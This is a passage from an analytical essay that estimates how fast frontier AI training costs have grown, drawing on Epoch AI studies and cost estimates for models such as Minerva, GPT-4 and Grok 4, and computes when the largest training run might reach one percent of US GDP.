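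The intervals mostly fit this explanation. A median of $120 million should give an interval of $24 million to $600 million, and Cottier published $29 million to $800 million. A median of $240 million should give $48 million to $1.2 billion, and he published $55 million to $1.5 billion. The ends of his intervals are 15 to 33 percent higher than expected, while his central figures are about 60 percent higher. The difference at the ends remains unexplained.

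If this is right, $380 million is a slightly odd starting point, because a forecast made in orders of magnitude (OOM) would more naturally start from the median, $240 million. That would lower the starting cost by 0.2 OOM and make the forecast date about a year later at Cottier's slower growth rate.

### A fuller cost model

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues replaced several of the 2023 assumptions with data. They collected 142 hardware prices, calculated costs from chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and included servers, networking and energy from the start.

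They also dropped the fixed two-year life. Old chips lose value mainly because new ones are better, so the study lets hardware lose value at the rate at which chips improve, 0.14 OOM per year:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware when training starts × training time in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 orders of magnitude per year converted to a continuous rate. At that rate, a 100-day run on new hardware uses up about 9 percent of the hardware's value. GPT-4's amortised cost was only 5 percent of the purchase price, which makes sense if the chips had already lost some value when the run began.

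For new chips with the same utilisation, the newer method gives a cost about 30 percent higher than the 2023 model, before adding energy costs. The 2023 model assumes that chips last two years, so a year of training uses up half a chip's price. The newer method's rate is at most about a third per year, but it applies to the chip, its server and its network connections, which together cost twice as much as the chip alone.

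The most expensive runs in the study were GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Cottier and colleagues gave a 90 percent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs, so the better data did little to narrow the scatter. The biggest remaining uncertainties were the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. Plausible changes to the depreciation rate moved the costs by 15 percent or less.

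Cottier and colleagues could test their cost model against only two systems with independently known costs and hardware. BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration trained with grant funding, cost about $1.2 million, if the final run's share of the budget matched its share of the energy. The amortised estimate was $0.8 million to $0.9 million, and the rental estimate was $2 million. OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, cost $1.98 million according to its training logbook. The amortised estimate was $0.7 million, and the rental estimate was $1.5 million.

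The amortised estimate was too low both times, by between a quarter and a third for BLOOM and by almost two-thirds for OPT-175B. Two systems are not enough to measure a bias, and both were much smaller than GPT-4. But they suggest that the amortised costs are, if anything, still too low.

### The runs nobody knows about

GPT-4 also revealed a much bigger problem with the 2023 starting cost. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, two months after Google published Minerva, but didn't announce it until March 2023. When Cottier's report came out in January 2023, he thought it more than 70 percent likely that Minerva was the most expensive run of 2022, even counting unannounced runs.

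By the later estimate, GPT-4 cost 12 times the $3.27 million estimated for Minerva. Some of that difference comes from the change of cost model, but GPT-4 is still three times as expensive when Minerva's cost is quadrupled to match Cottier's full correction. Adjusting for discounts or electricity could not have fixed the remaining gap, because the dataset didn't include the most expensive run.

### The starting cost today

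Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the most expensive known training run, at $490 million. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, enough to occupy 100,000 chips for more than three months, and that renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour. A second estimate, based on hardware depreciation instead of rental prices, gives a similar total, of which roughly $40 million is electricity. Because the two estimates agree, the main uncertainty is now the number of chip-hours, which depends on vague public statements by xAI about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 received.

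A rough check suggests that the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with a rental version of the formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Doing that many in 246 million chip-hours would require 57 percent utilisation at the chip's standard precision. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on a similar chip with slower connections, and even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems and spends much of the time generating them. At 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4 would have cost $800 million. But xAI may have used less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster, so the lower estimate of 246 million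 chip-hours remains possible.

At $490 million, the run cost about 0.0016 percent of US GDP at the time, which is 2.8 OOM below the one percent threshold.

Some newer run has probably cost more. The record in Poleg's chart, which extends to July 2026, is still only about ten times the cost of GPT-4, but developers' budgets have grown far larger. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million, or 7 percent of its compute spending, on final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic also devoted 7 percent to final runs, it spent about $1.3 billion on them in nine months, and a single run could have accounted for most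 of that.

Executives sometimes give higher figures, usually without saying what they include. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, twice what Denain and Wu attribute to all of OpenAI's final runs. *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a post on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Jeetu Patel, president of the networking company Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. If Patel meant the whole cost of developing a model and a tenth of it went to the final run, that run would have cost $300 million to $500 million, about as much as Grok 4. If he meant the final run alone, the starting cost is too low by almost a factor of ten.

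Developers could settle the question by publishing their chip-hours, but few do. Even in Cottier's dataset, which ends in 2022, only 78 of the 124 systems had a description of their hardware. Stock market listings have helped a little, since MiniMax and Z.ai had to report their total R&D compute spending. But they didn't break it down by model, and Denain and Wu's estimate for Hailuo 02, a MiniMax model, still ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

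## Measuring how fast the cost has grown

An error in the growth rate adds up every year, unlike an error in the starting cost, which shifts the crossing date only once. Epoch AI's main estimates of the growth rate range from 0.2 to 0.54 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Costs would take 14 years to grow the 2.8 OOM from Grok 4 to the threshold at the slowest rate, and just over 5 at the fastest. Most of the disagreement comes from which systems the researchers counted and which years they covered, and fairly little from how they estimated costs.

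### Fitting a line to past costs

Forecasters measure growth with log-linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past costs:

log10(cost) = *a* + *g* × date

The slope *g* is the growth rate in OOM per year, and *a* sets the height of the line. The best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points. Its slope is

*g* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

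where *t* is a system's date, *y* is the logarithm of its cost, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all systems.

Each system affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date, so systems near the start or end of the period affect it most. Suppose three systems cost $10,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2020 and $1 million in 2022. The slope is 0.5 OOM per year. Adding a system that cost $1 million in 2018, a hundred times what the line predicts for that year, lowers the slope to 0.23. Instead adding a 2020 system that cost a hundred times what the line predicts would raise the whole line but leave the slope at 0.5.

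In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier used a bootstrap to estimate how much the slope depends on the particular systems in his sample. From his 124 systems he drew 124 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all. He fitted a line to the new sample and repeated the process 1,000 times. His growth rate is the average of the 1,000 slopes, and his 90 percent interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

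In each round he also multiplied every system's computation by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, because those figures are estimates too. This moved the ends of the interval by at most 0.01.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. It comes from resampling the same 124 systems, so it cannot account for a missing run such as GPT-4. The method also assumes that costs followed one straight line throughout, and it does not show whether that line will continue.

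### Subtracting cheaper chips

There is a quick way to check the regression. The cost of a run is its computation divided by the number of operations a dollar buys, and on a logarithmic scale division becomes subtraction:

growth in cost = growth in computation − growth in operations per dollar

In the data Cottier had, the computation used to train notable systems doubled every 5.6 months, or 0.65 OOM per year. GPU performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or 0.12 OOM per year. The difference implies that cost grew by 0.53 OOM per year, close to the 0.51 he found by regression. This is a check on the arithmetic more than independent evidence, because his trend-price costs use much the same data.

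The shortcut is most useful when someone publishes new figures for computation or chips but nobody has redone the regression. It assumes that how busy developers keep their chips and how often they replace them stay constant over time.

The estimate of cost growth depends mainly on the figure for computation, which grows much faster than chips improve. Lohn and Musser did the same subtraction with computation growing at 1.1 OOM per year and operations per dollar at 0.08, and got cost growth of about 1.0 OOM (a factor of ten) per year, roughly twice Cottier's rate. Using his chip figure instead of theirs would change the result by only 0.04 OOM per year.

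### All notable systems

Cottier's sample came from a database of "milestone" systems. To qualify, a system generally had to advance the state of the art and also have more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or a prominent use. Citations take years to build up, so the database's compilers chose systems from 2020 onwards partly by judgement. Cottier kept the systems from after 2006 whose computation had been estimated.

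Cottier found that training cost grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year across all 124 systems when he used trend prices for chips, with a 90 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.57. His estimate was 0.44 OOM per year, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.52, when he used actual GPU prices for the 48 systems trained on Nvidia GPUs.

The lower growth rate comes from leaving out 76 systems, including many of Google's, rather than from using actual prices. When he applied trend prices to the same 48 systems, the slope was again 0.44. Actual prices made the costs about twice as high, but fairly evenly over the years, so they raised the trend line without changing its slope.

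Cottier trusted the growth rate based on trend prices more because it came from a larger sample. He combined the two rates in a weighted mixture and got 0.49 orders of magnitude per year, with a 90 percent interval of 0.37 to 0.56. The 2032 date is based on this rate.

However, 0.49 is the growth rate for the average notable system, and the forecast is about the most expensive one. On the trend-price line, the average system cost two cents in 2009 and about $80,000 in mid-2022, when Minerva cost $3.27 million. Using the average's growth rate for the most expensive system works only if that system stays about the same distance above the average. In Cottier's data, the distance shrank from 3.7 OOM for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to 1.7 OOM for PaLM in 2022.

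### Why the largest systems seemed to grow more slowly

Cottier also fitted a line to the costs of 25 "large-scale" systems, which had used unusually large amounts of computation for their time. He took most of them from earlier research on computing trends and added five recent ones, including PaLM and Minerva, which he chose by looking at a chart. Their costs grew by only 0.2 OOM per year between October 2015 and June 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 0.1 to 0.4. Using actual prices gave the same growth rate, but for only six systems, and he recommended not using that result.

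Cottier rounded the slope from 0.25 to 0.2 because the sample was small. At the rounded slope, costs would take 24 years to grow from Minerva's to the threshold, compared with 19 years at 0.25.

The growth is slow mainly because the most extreme outliers, AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, appeared near the start of the period. They cost far more than anything else at the time, so they raise the left end of the line, as the $1 million system does in the example above, and make the later large systems stand out less.

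The researchers' choice of systems probably flattened the cost trend too, because they picked systems far enough above the general trend in computation. Cottier and colleagues later tried a similar rule, choosing models by their distance from the trend, and found slower cost growth than with the other rules they tested. The rule excluded many early models, so even the cheapest models left at the start of the sample were too expensive.

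The two trends also cannot both continue. In mid-2022, the trend lines were at about $1 million for large-scale systems and $80,000 for all systems, a difference of 1.1 OOM. With the large-scale trend growing at 0.2 OOM per year and the other at 0.51, the average system would cost as much as a large-scale one in about three and a half years, around the start of 2026. Cottier's own projections for 2030 are $500 million for the average system and $80 million for a large-scale one. The average system cannot cost more than a large-scale one, so either large-scale costs had to grow faster or average costs had to grow more slowly.

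Cottier recognised this, but he thought that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly, and that the AlphaGo outliers only made its future growth less certain. The record cost did grow by only 0.07 OOM per year between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and Minerva in June 2022, but that slow growth reflects how unusual AlphaGo Zero was more than how fast budgets for large models were growing. The large-scale rate therefore seems wrong as a measure of past growth, although a forecaster might still choose 0.2 OOM per year as a guess about the future.

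### How the choice of years changes the rate

Cottier repeated the regressions for shorter periods. The table gives the growth rate in OOM per year, the 90 percent interval and the number of systems.

| Period | Trend prices | Actual prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2022 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57), 124 systems | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52), 48 systems |
| 2009 to August 2015 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75), 23 systems | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14), 9 systems |
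| September 2015 to 2022 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61), 101 systems | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.55), 39 systems |
| October 2017 to 2022 | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.80), 83 systems | |

With trend prices, the rate stays between 0.44 and 0.58, and the intervals overlap. Cottier considered this reasonably robust. The range still affects the forecast, because growing from Minerva's cost to the threshold takes 11 years at 0.44 and a little over 8 at 0.58.

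The last two rows show how much a few outliers matter. Cottier chose October 2017 as the starting point to leave out every AlphaGo system. Moving the start by two years removed only 18 systems but raised the rate from 0.44 to 0.58.

Actual prices give a much wider range, from 0.35 to 0.84, and the intervals for the early and late periods don't overlap. These figures would mean that growth slowed by more than half after 2015, but the early one comes from nine systems, and Cottier gave it little weight.

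The intervals for the shorter periods are also two to four times as wide as those for the whole period. Cottier attributed this to more varied costs after 2015, when very large systems appeared alongside ordinary ones. A shorter period would widen the intervals even if costs varied no more, because the same scatter changes the slope of a short trend line more than that of a long one. Using only recent data to get a more relevant growth rate therefore makes the estimate less precise.

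### Models near the frontier

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues used a different sample, limited to the most compute-intensive models. They started with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid counting the same run twice, then kept only models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when released, which left 41.

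The cost of training these models grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. That is 0.38 orders of magnitude per year, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.47, so Cottier's earlier figure of 0.49 is just above that range.

Other intervals for the same study have been published. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) for Epoch AI's website, gives 2.0 to 3.1. This is a 95 percent interval, so it is wider than one at a lower confidence level would be, and it is based on up to 45 models.

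A top-ten rule suits the forecast better than either of the 2023 samples. Its threshold rises as models get bigger, so it excludes small academic systems but keeps early frontier models. Adding more minor systems to the database would shift the average, and so change any sample chosen by distance from it, but wouldn't change which models make the top ten. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 instead gave similar growth rates.

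The sample still includes more than the record-cost runs, because it ranks models by computation rather than cost. Models in the same year's top ten can cost very different amounts. In Epoch AI's table of 59 such models, those from 2021 range from $4,000 for ViT-G/14, an image-recognition model, to $4 million for Megatron-Turing NLG. The fitted line accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

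The same table also shows how fast the record cost has grown. GNMT, Google's 2016 translation model, cost $200,000, and Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, which implies growth of 0.39 OOM per year. Starting instead from OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that played the video game Dota 2 and cost $4 million, gives 0.38. A rate based on two systems is sensitive to which two are chosen, and GPT-4 to Grok 4 gives 0.47. But over the longer periods, the record seems to have grown about as fast as the top ten, as the forecast requires.

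Cottier and colleagues also tested how the rate changes with the way of measuring cost.

| Measure of cost | Yearly factor (90% interval) | OOM per year | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.9) | 0.38 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.7) | 0.47 | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1) | 0.40 | 36 |
| Purchase of the hardware | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.0) | 0.40 | 40 |

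The purchase price of the hardware for a single model is 10 to 100 times the amortised cost, but amortised, rental and purchase costs all grow at almost the same rate. Changing the depreciation rate, or the time between buying the hardware and starting the run, also made no significant difference to the growth rate.

Leaving out Google's TPUs did make a significant difference. One possible reason is that the study prices every TPU generation at roughly $5,000, while the price of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose from $5,699 for the 2016 model to $15,000 for the 2020 one. If Google's costs per chip rose as well, the true growth rate is somewhat above 2.4. But the sample without TPUs has only 22 models and leaves out most of what Google trained, so its figure of 3.0 is not clearly better.

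*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 per year between 2019 and 2025. The paper gives two reasons why this is lower than the 2.4 figure: training runs have been getting longer, and research staff account for a growing share of development costs. The second reason doesn't apply, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy.

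Longer runs are enough to explain it, because they use up more of a machine's value. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, and 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7. Cottier and colleagues use 1.2 for training time, which would give about 2.3. The cost of a run has therefore grown partly because clusters are bigger and partly because each run uses them for longer.

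### Epoch AI's later figures

Epoch AI has since published two faster rates. The title of Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies growth by a factor of 2.8 per year, or 0.45 OOM. The text gives a factor of 2.4 per year, which is a doubling every nine and a half months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, also gives the two figures together.

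The costs in Epoch AI's table suggest an explanation, because the slope of a line fitted to them clearly depends on the period it covers. The fits are approximate, since the costs are rounded to one digit.

| Models released | OOM per year | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2023 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 9.4 months |
| 2016 to 2024 | 0.42 | 2.6 | 8.6 months |
| 2016 to 2025 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 8.2 months |
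| 2020 to 2025 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |

For models up to 2023, where the 2024 study stopped, costs grew by the same factor of 2.4 a year that the study found. Adding the newer models shortens the doubling time to about eight months. Epoch AI most likely updated the title as it added models and left the older rate in the text. A forecaster who wants the figure that fits the longer record should use eight months, which is not equivalent to a factor of 2.4 a year.

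The latest rate, from the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's trends page, is a factor of 3.5 per year, which is 0.54 OOM or a doubling every six and a half months. The shortcut of subtracting 0.17 OOM per year for chips from 0.70 for computation gives nearly the same result, 0.53. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the yearly improvement in chips is 36 to 66 percent, and the ends of that interval imply that cost grows by a factor of between 3.0 and 3.7 per year.

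This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the growth of computation. The two inputs also cover different years, with the computation figure starting in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to make up most new purchases, so a shortcut based on one or two years of chip data could be far off.

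Much of the rise from 2.4 to 3.5 comes from starting in 2020 instead of 2016, rather than from faster growth. As in the 2023 data, a later start leaves out expensive early systems such as AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five. Those systems played games, whereas the 3.5 figure relates to a trend in language models. Costs for the table's top-ten models grew even faster over the later period, by a factor of 4.6, although with only 38 models the 90 percent interval runs from about 3.5 to 6.

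Which growth rate to use depends on whether the AlphaGo systems belong in the history. Cottier kept them in 2023 because he expected the first transformative AI to be among the most expensive systems ever trained, and they were a precedent for that. This is a good reason to count them as records, but a weaker reason to use them to estimate the growth rate, since DeepMind's spending on Go is weak evidence of how fast language model budgets are rising. The argument for the longer period is that a forecaster with ten years of data is less likely to mistake a boom for a trend. Both choices are defensible, and using 0.38 instead of 0.54 OOM per year for the remaining 2.8 OOM makes the forecast about two years later.

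### Why company spending is a different series

A developer's total compute spending includes experiments and the cost of serving customers, so its growth should not replace any of these rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 per year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3. The closeness of these figures to 3.5 does not confirm that rate.

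A company's total spending and the cost of its largest training run grow at the same rate only if the largest run's share of that spending stays constant. If spending quadruples each year while that share halves, the cost of the largest run only doubles. The share does change, as Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 showed.

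## Computing the naive crossing date

The formula for the crossing date follows from the assumption behind any naive extrapolation, that the record cost grows by the same factor every year. If the record run costs *C* dollars at the starting date, the record *n* years later is

cost after *n* years = *C* × 10^(*g* × *n*)

where *g* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. The crossing comes when this cost equals the threshold, *T*. Taking base-10 logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into addition, and rearranging gives the number of years:

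log10(*T*) = log10(*C*) + *g* × *n*

*n* = (log10(*T*) − log10(*C*)) ÷ *g*

The gap is the difference between the two logarithms. The crossing date is the starting date plus the gap divided by the growth rate.

In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier started from Minerva, which Google published at the end of June 2022, or 2022.5 as a decimal. Its estimated cost of $3.27 million is 10^6.51 dollars, and the threshold of $233 billion is 10^11.37 dollars. With his growth rate for all notable systems, the calculation is

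2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 = 2022.5 + 9.9 = 2032.4

Cottier also ran the calculation with 0.2 OOM per year, his rate for large-scale systems. The same gap then takes 24.3 years to close, and the crossing date becomes 2047.

His 90 percent intervals come from the same formula. For the faster rate he gave 2031 to 2036, the dates for the two ends of his growth-rate interval, 0.56 and 0.37 OOM per year. For the slower rate he gave 2035 to 2071, which match growth of 0.4 and 0.1 OOM per year. Both ranges use a fixed cost of $3.27 million for Minerva, even though he thought the estimated cost of any one system could be off by a factor of five.

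The starting cost and starting date must come from the same point on the trend line, but any point on the line gives the same crossing date. Cottier's projected cost of $60 million for the start of 2025 also gives 2032 at 0.49 OOM per year, because he got that figure by extending the line from Minerva at almost the same rate. Updating the forecast therefore requires the cost of an actual training run.

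### An updated baseline

The most expensive known run is now Grok 4's, at an estimated $490 million in mid-2025, when one percent of US GDP was about $305 billion. The growth rate of 0.38 OOM per year comes from models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. These inputs give

2025.5 + log10($305 billion ÷ $490 million) ÷ 0.38 = 2025.5 + 7.35 ≈ 2032.9

or 2033 to the nearest year.

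The growth rate is the most debatable of these inputs. The record cost has grown at about this rate since 2016, but there is a case for a faster rate. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Dividing that by the recent 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips gives cost growth of 0.44 OOM per year, which is also the slope for top-ten models released between 2016 and 2025. At that rate, the crossing comes in late 2031.

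The table gives the date for three starting runs and four growth rates. The threshold is $233 billion for Minerva and GPT-4, and $305 billion for Grok 4.

| Starting run | 0.2 OOM per year | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 2046.8 | 2035.3 | 2032.4 | 2031.5 |
| GPT-4, $40 million, March 2023 | 2042.0 | 2033.1 | 2030.9 | 2030.2 |
| Grok 4, $490 million, mid-2025 | 2039.5 | 2032.9 | 2031.2 | 2030.7 |

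With growth of 0.38 OOM per year, starting from GPT-4 or Grok 4 gives almost the same crossing date, so the updated baseline does not depend on Grok 4 alone. With growth of 0.2 OOM per year, starting from Grok 4 instead of Minerva moves the date seven years earlier, because the estimated record cost rose much faster than 0.2 OOM per year between the two models.

The crossing date is less than half a year later than Cottier's forecast of 2032, even though the starting cost is 150 times higher and the growth rate is lower. Most of the increase in the starting cost is growth that his forecast already included. His line from Minerva reaches just under $100 million by mid-2025, and Grok 4 cost about five times that. At 0.49 OOM per year, this higher cost makes the date 1.4 years earlier. The higher threshold makes it 0.2 years later, and switching to the slower growth rate adds another 1.7 years.

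This agreement is weak confirmation, because the changes correct unrelated errors that happened to have opposite effects. The old starting cost was too low, and the old growth rate described the average notable system instead of the largest ones. Fixing only the starting cost would have moved the date to 2031, and fixing only the growth rate would have moved it to 2035.

### How far each input moves the date

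Multiplying the starting cost by a factor *k* makes the crossing earlier by

log10(*k*) ÷ *g* years

Doubling the starting cost makes the crossing earlier by one doubling time, which is 0.8 years at the baseline's 0.38 OOM per year. If Grok 4 cost $800 million, as it would have at a more typical utilisation, the baseline date moves from late 2032 to spring 2032. If an undisclosed run from the same period cost ten times as much as Grok 4, the date moves to early 2030. Multiplying the threshold by *k* delays the crossing by as many years as multiplying the starting cost by *k* brings it forward.

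The size of the gap doesn't affect this rule, but it does affect how much the growth rate matters. A small change in the growth rate moves the date by roughly

gap × change in growth rate ÷ *g*²

Lowering the rate from 0.38 to 0.37 delays the crossing from Grok 4 by about ten weeks. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.19 delays the crossing by nine months, or by 15 months if the forecast starts from Minerva, where the gap is wider. The second decimal place of the rate therefore matters much more when growth is slow.

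So far the threshold has been a fixed number of dollars. If it is one percent of GDP in whatever year the run takes place, it rises as the economy grows. What matters then is the cost of the run as a share of GDP. If GDP grows by *h* OOM per year, that share grows by *g* − *h*, and the formula becomes

crossing date = starting date + gap ÷ (*g* − *h*)

Real GDP growth of 2 percent a year is 0.0086 OOM per year. Subtracting this from the growth rate of training costs delays both Cottier's naive date and the updated baseline by about 0.2 years, which moves the baseline to the start of 2033. If costs grow from Grok 4 at 0.2 OOM per year, the delay is 0.6 years and the crossing comes in early 2040. As with a fixed threshold, inflation has to be included in both the cost and GDP growth rates or in neither.

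The correction would matter more if AI made the economy grow much faster. If GDP grew at 10 percent a year, the baseline crossing would come 0.9 years later, and the crossing with costs growing at 0.2 OOM per year would come 3.7 years later. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy before the crossing should therefore not use a fixed threshold, particularly if they assume costs will grow slowly.

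### Where other naive dates come from

The earliest dates come from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), which projected when a training run would cost as much as the entire US GDP, assuming GDP grew by 3 percent a year. The date was June 2026 if the price of computation stayed constant, November 2026 if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

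One percent of GDP is two orders of magnitude lower, which their trend covers in about two years. The same calculation therefore puts the one percent crossing between mid-2024 and early 2025, at least seven years before Cottier's date.

Lohn and Musser took their starting cost from a trend line rather than a real training run. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days, the amount a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. At Google Cloud's prices, one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. GPT-3 needed about 3,600 of them, or $1.65 million, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. But according to the trend line, which OpenAI researchers first drew in 2018, the largest model at the time of GPT-3 should have needed 20,000 petaFLOPS-days. By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached more than a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost over $450 million.

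The growth rate, 1.06 orders of magnitude per year, came from the same trend line. Using either that growth rate or the $450 million starting cost alone in Cottier's calculation moves his date from 2032 to 2027, and using both moves it to 2024.

When costs grow that fast, the other inputs hardly affect the crossing date. Lohn and Musser put the Apollo programme's annual cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $450 billion when they wrote, and found that the trend would pass it in October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's figure for Apollo's peak year is 0.4 percent. Using that figure instead lowers the benchmark by a factor of more than five but makes the crossing date only eight months earlier.

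*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), a *Fortune* article, describes a later Epoch AI projection in which the hardware cost of the most expensive run reaches $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year because computation was growing fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. Dividing 4 by 1.3 gives annual growth of about 3.1 times, or 0.49 OOM, the same as Cottier's rate. If the $140 billion refers to the start of 2030, the projected cost reaches $233 billion about five months later, two years before Cottier's date.

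The difference must come from the starting cost, since the growth rates are the same. Cottier's line from Minerva reaches only about $15 billion at the start of 2030. Extending the newer line back to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives a cost of nearly $70 million. That falls between later estimates of GPT-4's amortised cost ($40 million) and rental cost (about $80 million), which suggests that Epoch AI had updated the starting cost to include GPT-4. Sevilla called the line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", and the chart showed a very wide range around it.

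Meyer also reports that Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed the whole US GDP around the mid-2030s. Cottier's numbers imply about the same date, since his line reaches the whole of 2021 GDP in 2036.

Some executives' forecasts have no published method but still imply a growth rate. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Amodei suggested models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. That is a tenfold increase (1 OOM) in a year, close to the rate Lohn and Musser had extrapolated. Continuing at that rate from $10 billion in mid-2025 would put the crossing around the end of 2026.

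A recent Deutsche Bank figure is based on an assumed compute requirement rather than an extrapolation. The Chinese news portal Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026) reports that the bank's researchers assumed that training an AI with general human-level abilities would take 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times as many as Grok 4. They estimated that finishing the training in four months on Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips would require about 7.8 million chips, 26 gigawatts of power and $900 billion of hardware.

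The $900 billion is the price of buying the hardware, so it isn't comparable to the threshold, which applies to the cost of a run. The bank also estimated that if technology keeps improving and costs keep falling, the hardware might cost $200 billion by 2030 and the run about $20 billion. The run would then use up a tenth of the hardware's value, close to the 11 percent that Cottier and colleagues' depreciation method gives for four months. A tenth of today's $900 billion is $90 billion, or less than 0.3 percent of US GDP.

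Deutsche Bank's calculation fixes the amount of computation and estimates how its price will fall, whereas a naive extrapolation estimates how much developers will spend. The updated baseline reaches $20 billion in late 2029, so if the trend continues and the bank's prices are right, a developer could afford a run of 10^30 operations around then.

### What a naive date is good for

A naive date is a baseline from which to argue. Anyone who expects a later crossing than 2033 has to believe that growth will slow, that the starting cost is too high or that the threshold should be higher. Turning the formula around shows how large a change in growth a given date requires:

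*g* = gap ÷ years until the crossing

For example, a crossing at the start of 2040 would mean average growth of 0.19 OOM per year from mid-2025, half the baseline rate. A crossing at the start of 2029 would need 0.8 OOM per year, a more than sixfold increase in cost every year. A forecaster may find it easier to judge the plausibility of these growth rates than of the dates.

The other use, and the one Lohn and Musser intended, is to test how long a trend can last. Their trend line passed the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend even $13.25 billion on one model, so they concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Their evidence was that the trend led to implausibly early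 dates, so the fact that nobody spent the money does not count against their conclusion.

The updated baseline also becomes impossible, but later. Its projected cost reaches all of 2025 US GDP in early 2038, so growth of 0.38 OOM per year has to end before then unless the economy becomes far larger.

Company budgets suggest a tighter limit. Under the baseline, a run at the start of 2030 would cost about $25 billion. OpenAI expects to spend twice that on compute in 2026, which is triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. One large developer could therefore pay for the 2030 run from a compute budget of today's size, but the run would take up half of it.

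The last three years of the trend are much harder to fund. A $305 billion run would cost six times OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026. If the run took up a tenth of the developer's compute spending, the developer would need a compute budget of about $3 trillion, or 10 percent of 2025 US GDP. To reach that, OpenAI's compute budget would have to nearly double every year until the crossing. That is slower than its recent tripling, but the growth would have to last more than six years and reach a scale at which no company has ever operated.

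The power supply would have to grow too. At Deutsche Bank's ratios, a four-month run costing $305 billion would need about $3 trillion of hardware, drawing nearly 90 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, it would still need more than seven times as much by the end of 2032, unless hardware by then draws less power per dollar of cost.

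## Judging whether growth will slow

The cost of the largest run is the product of three quantities:

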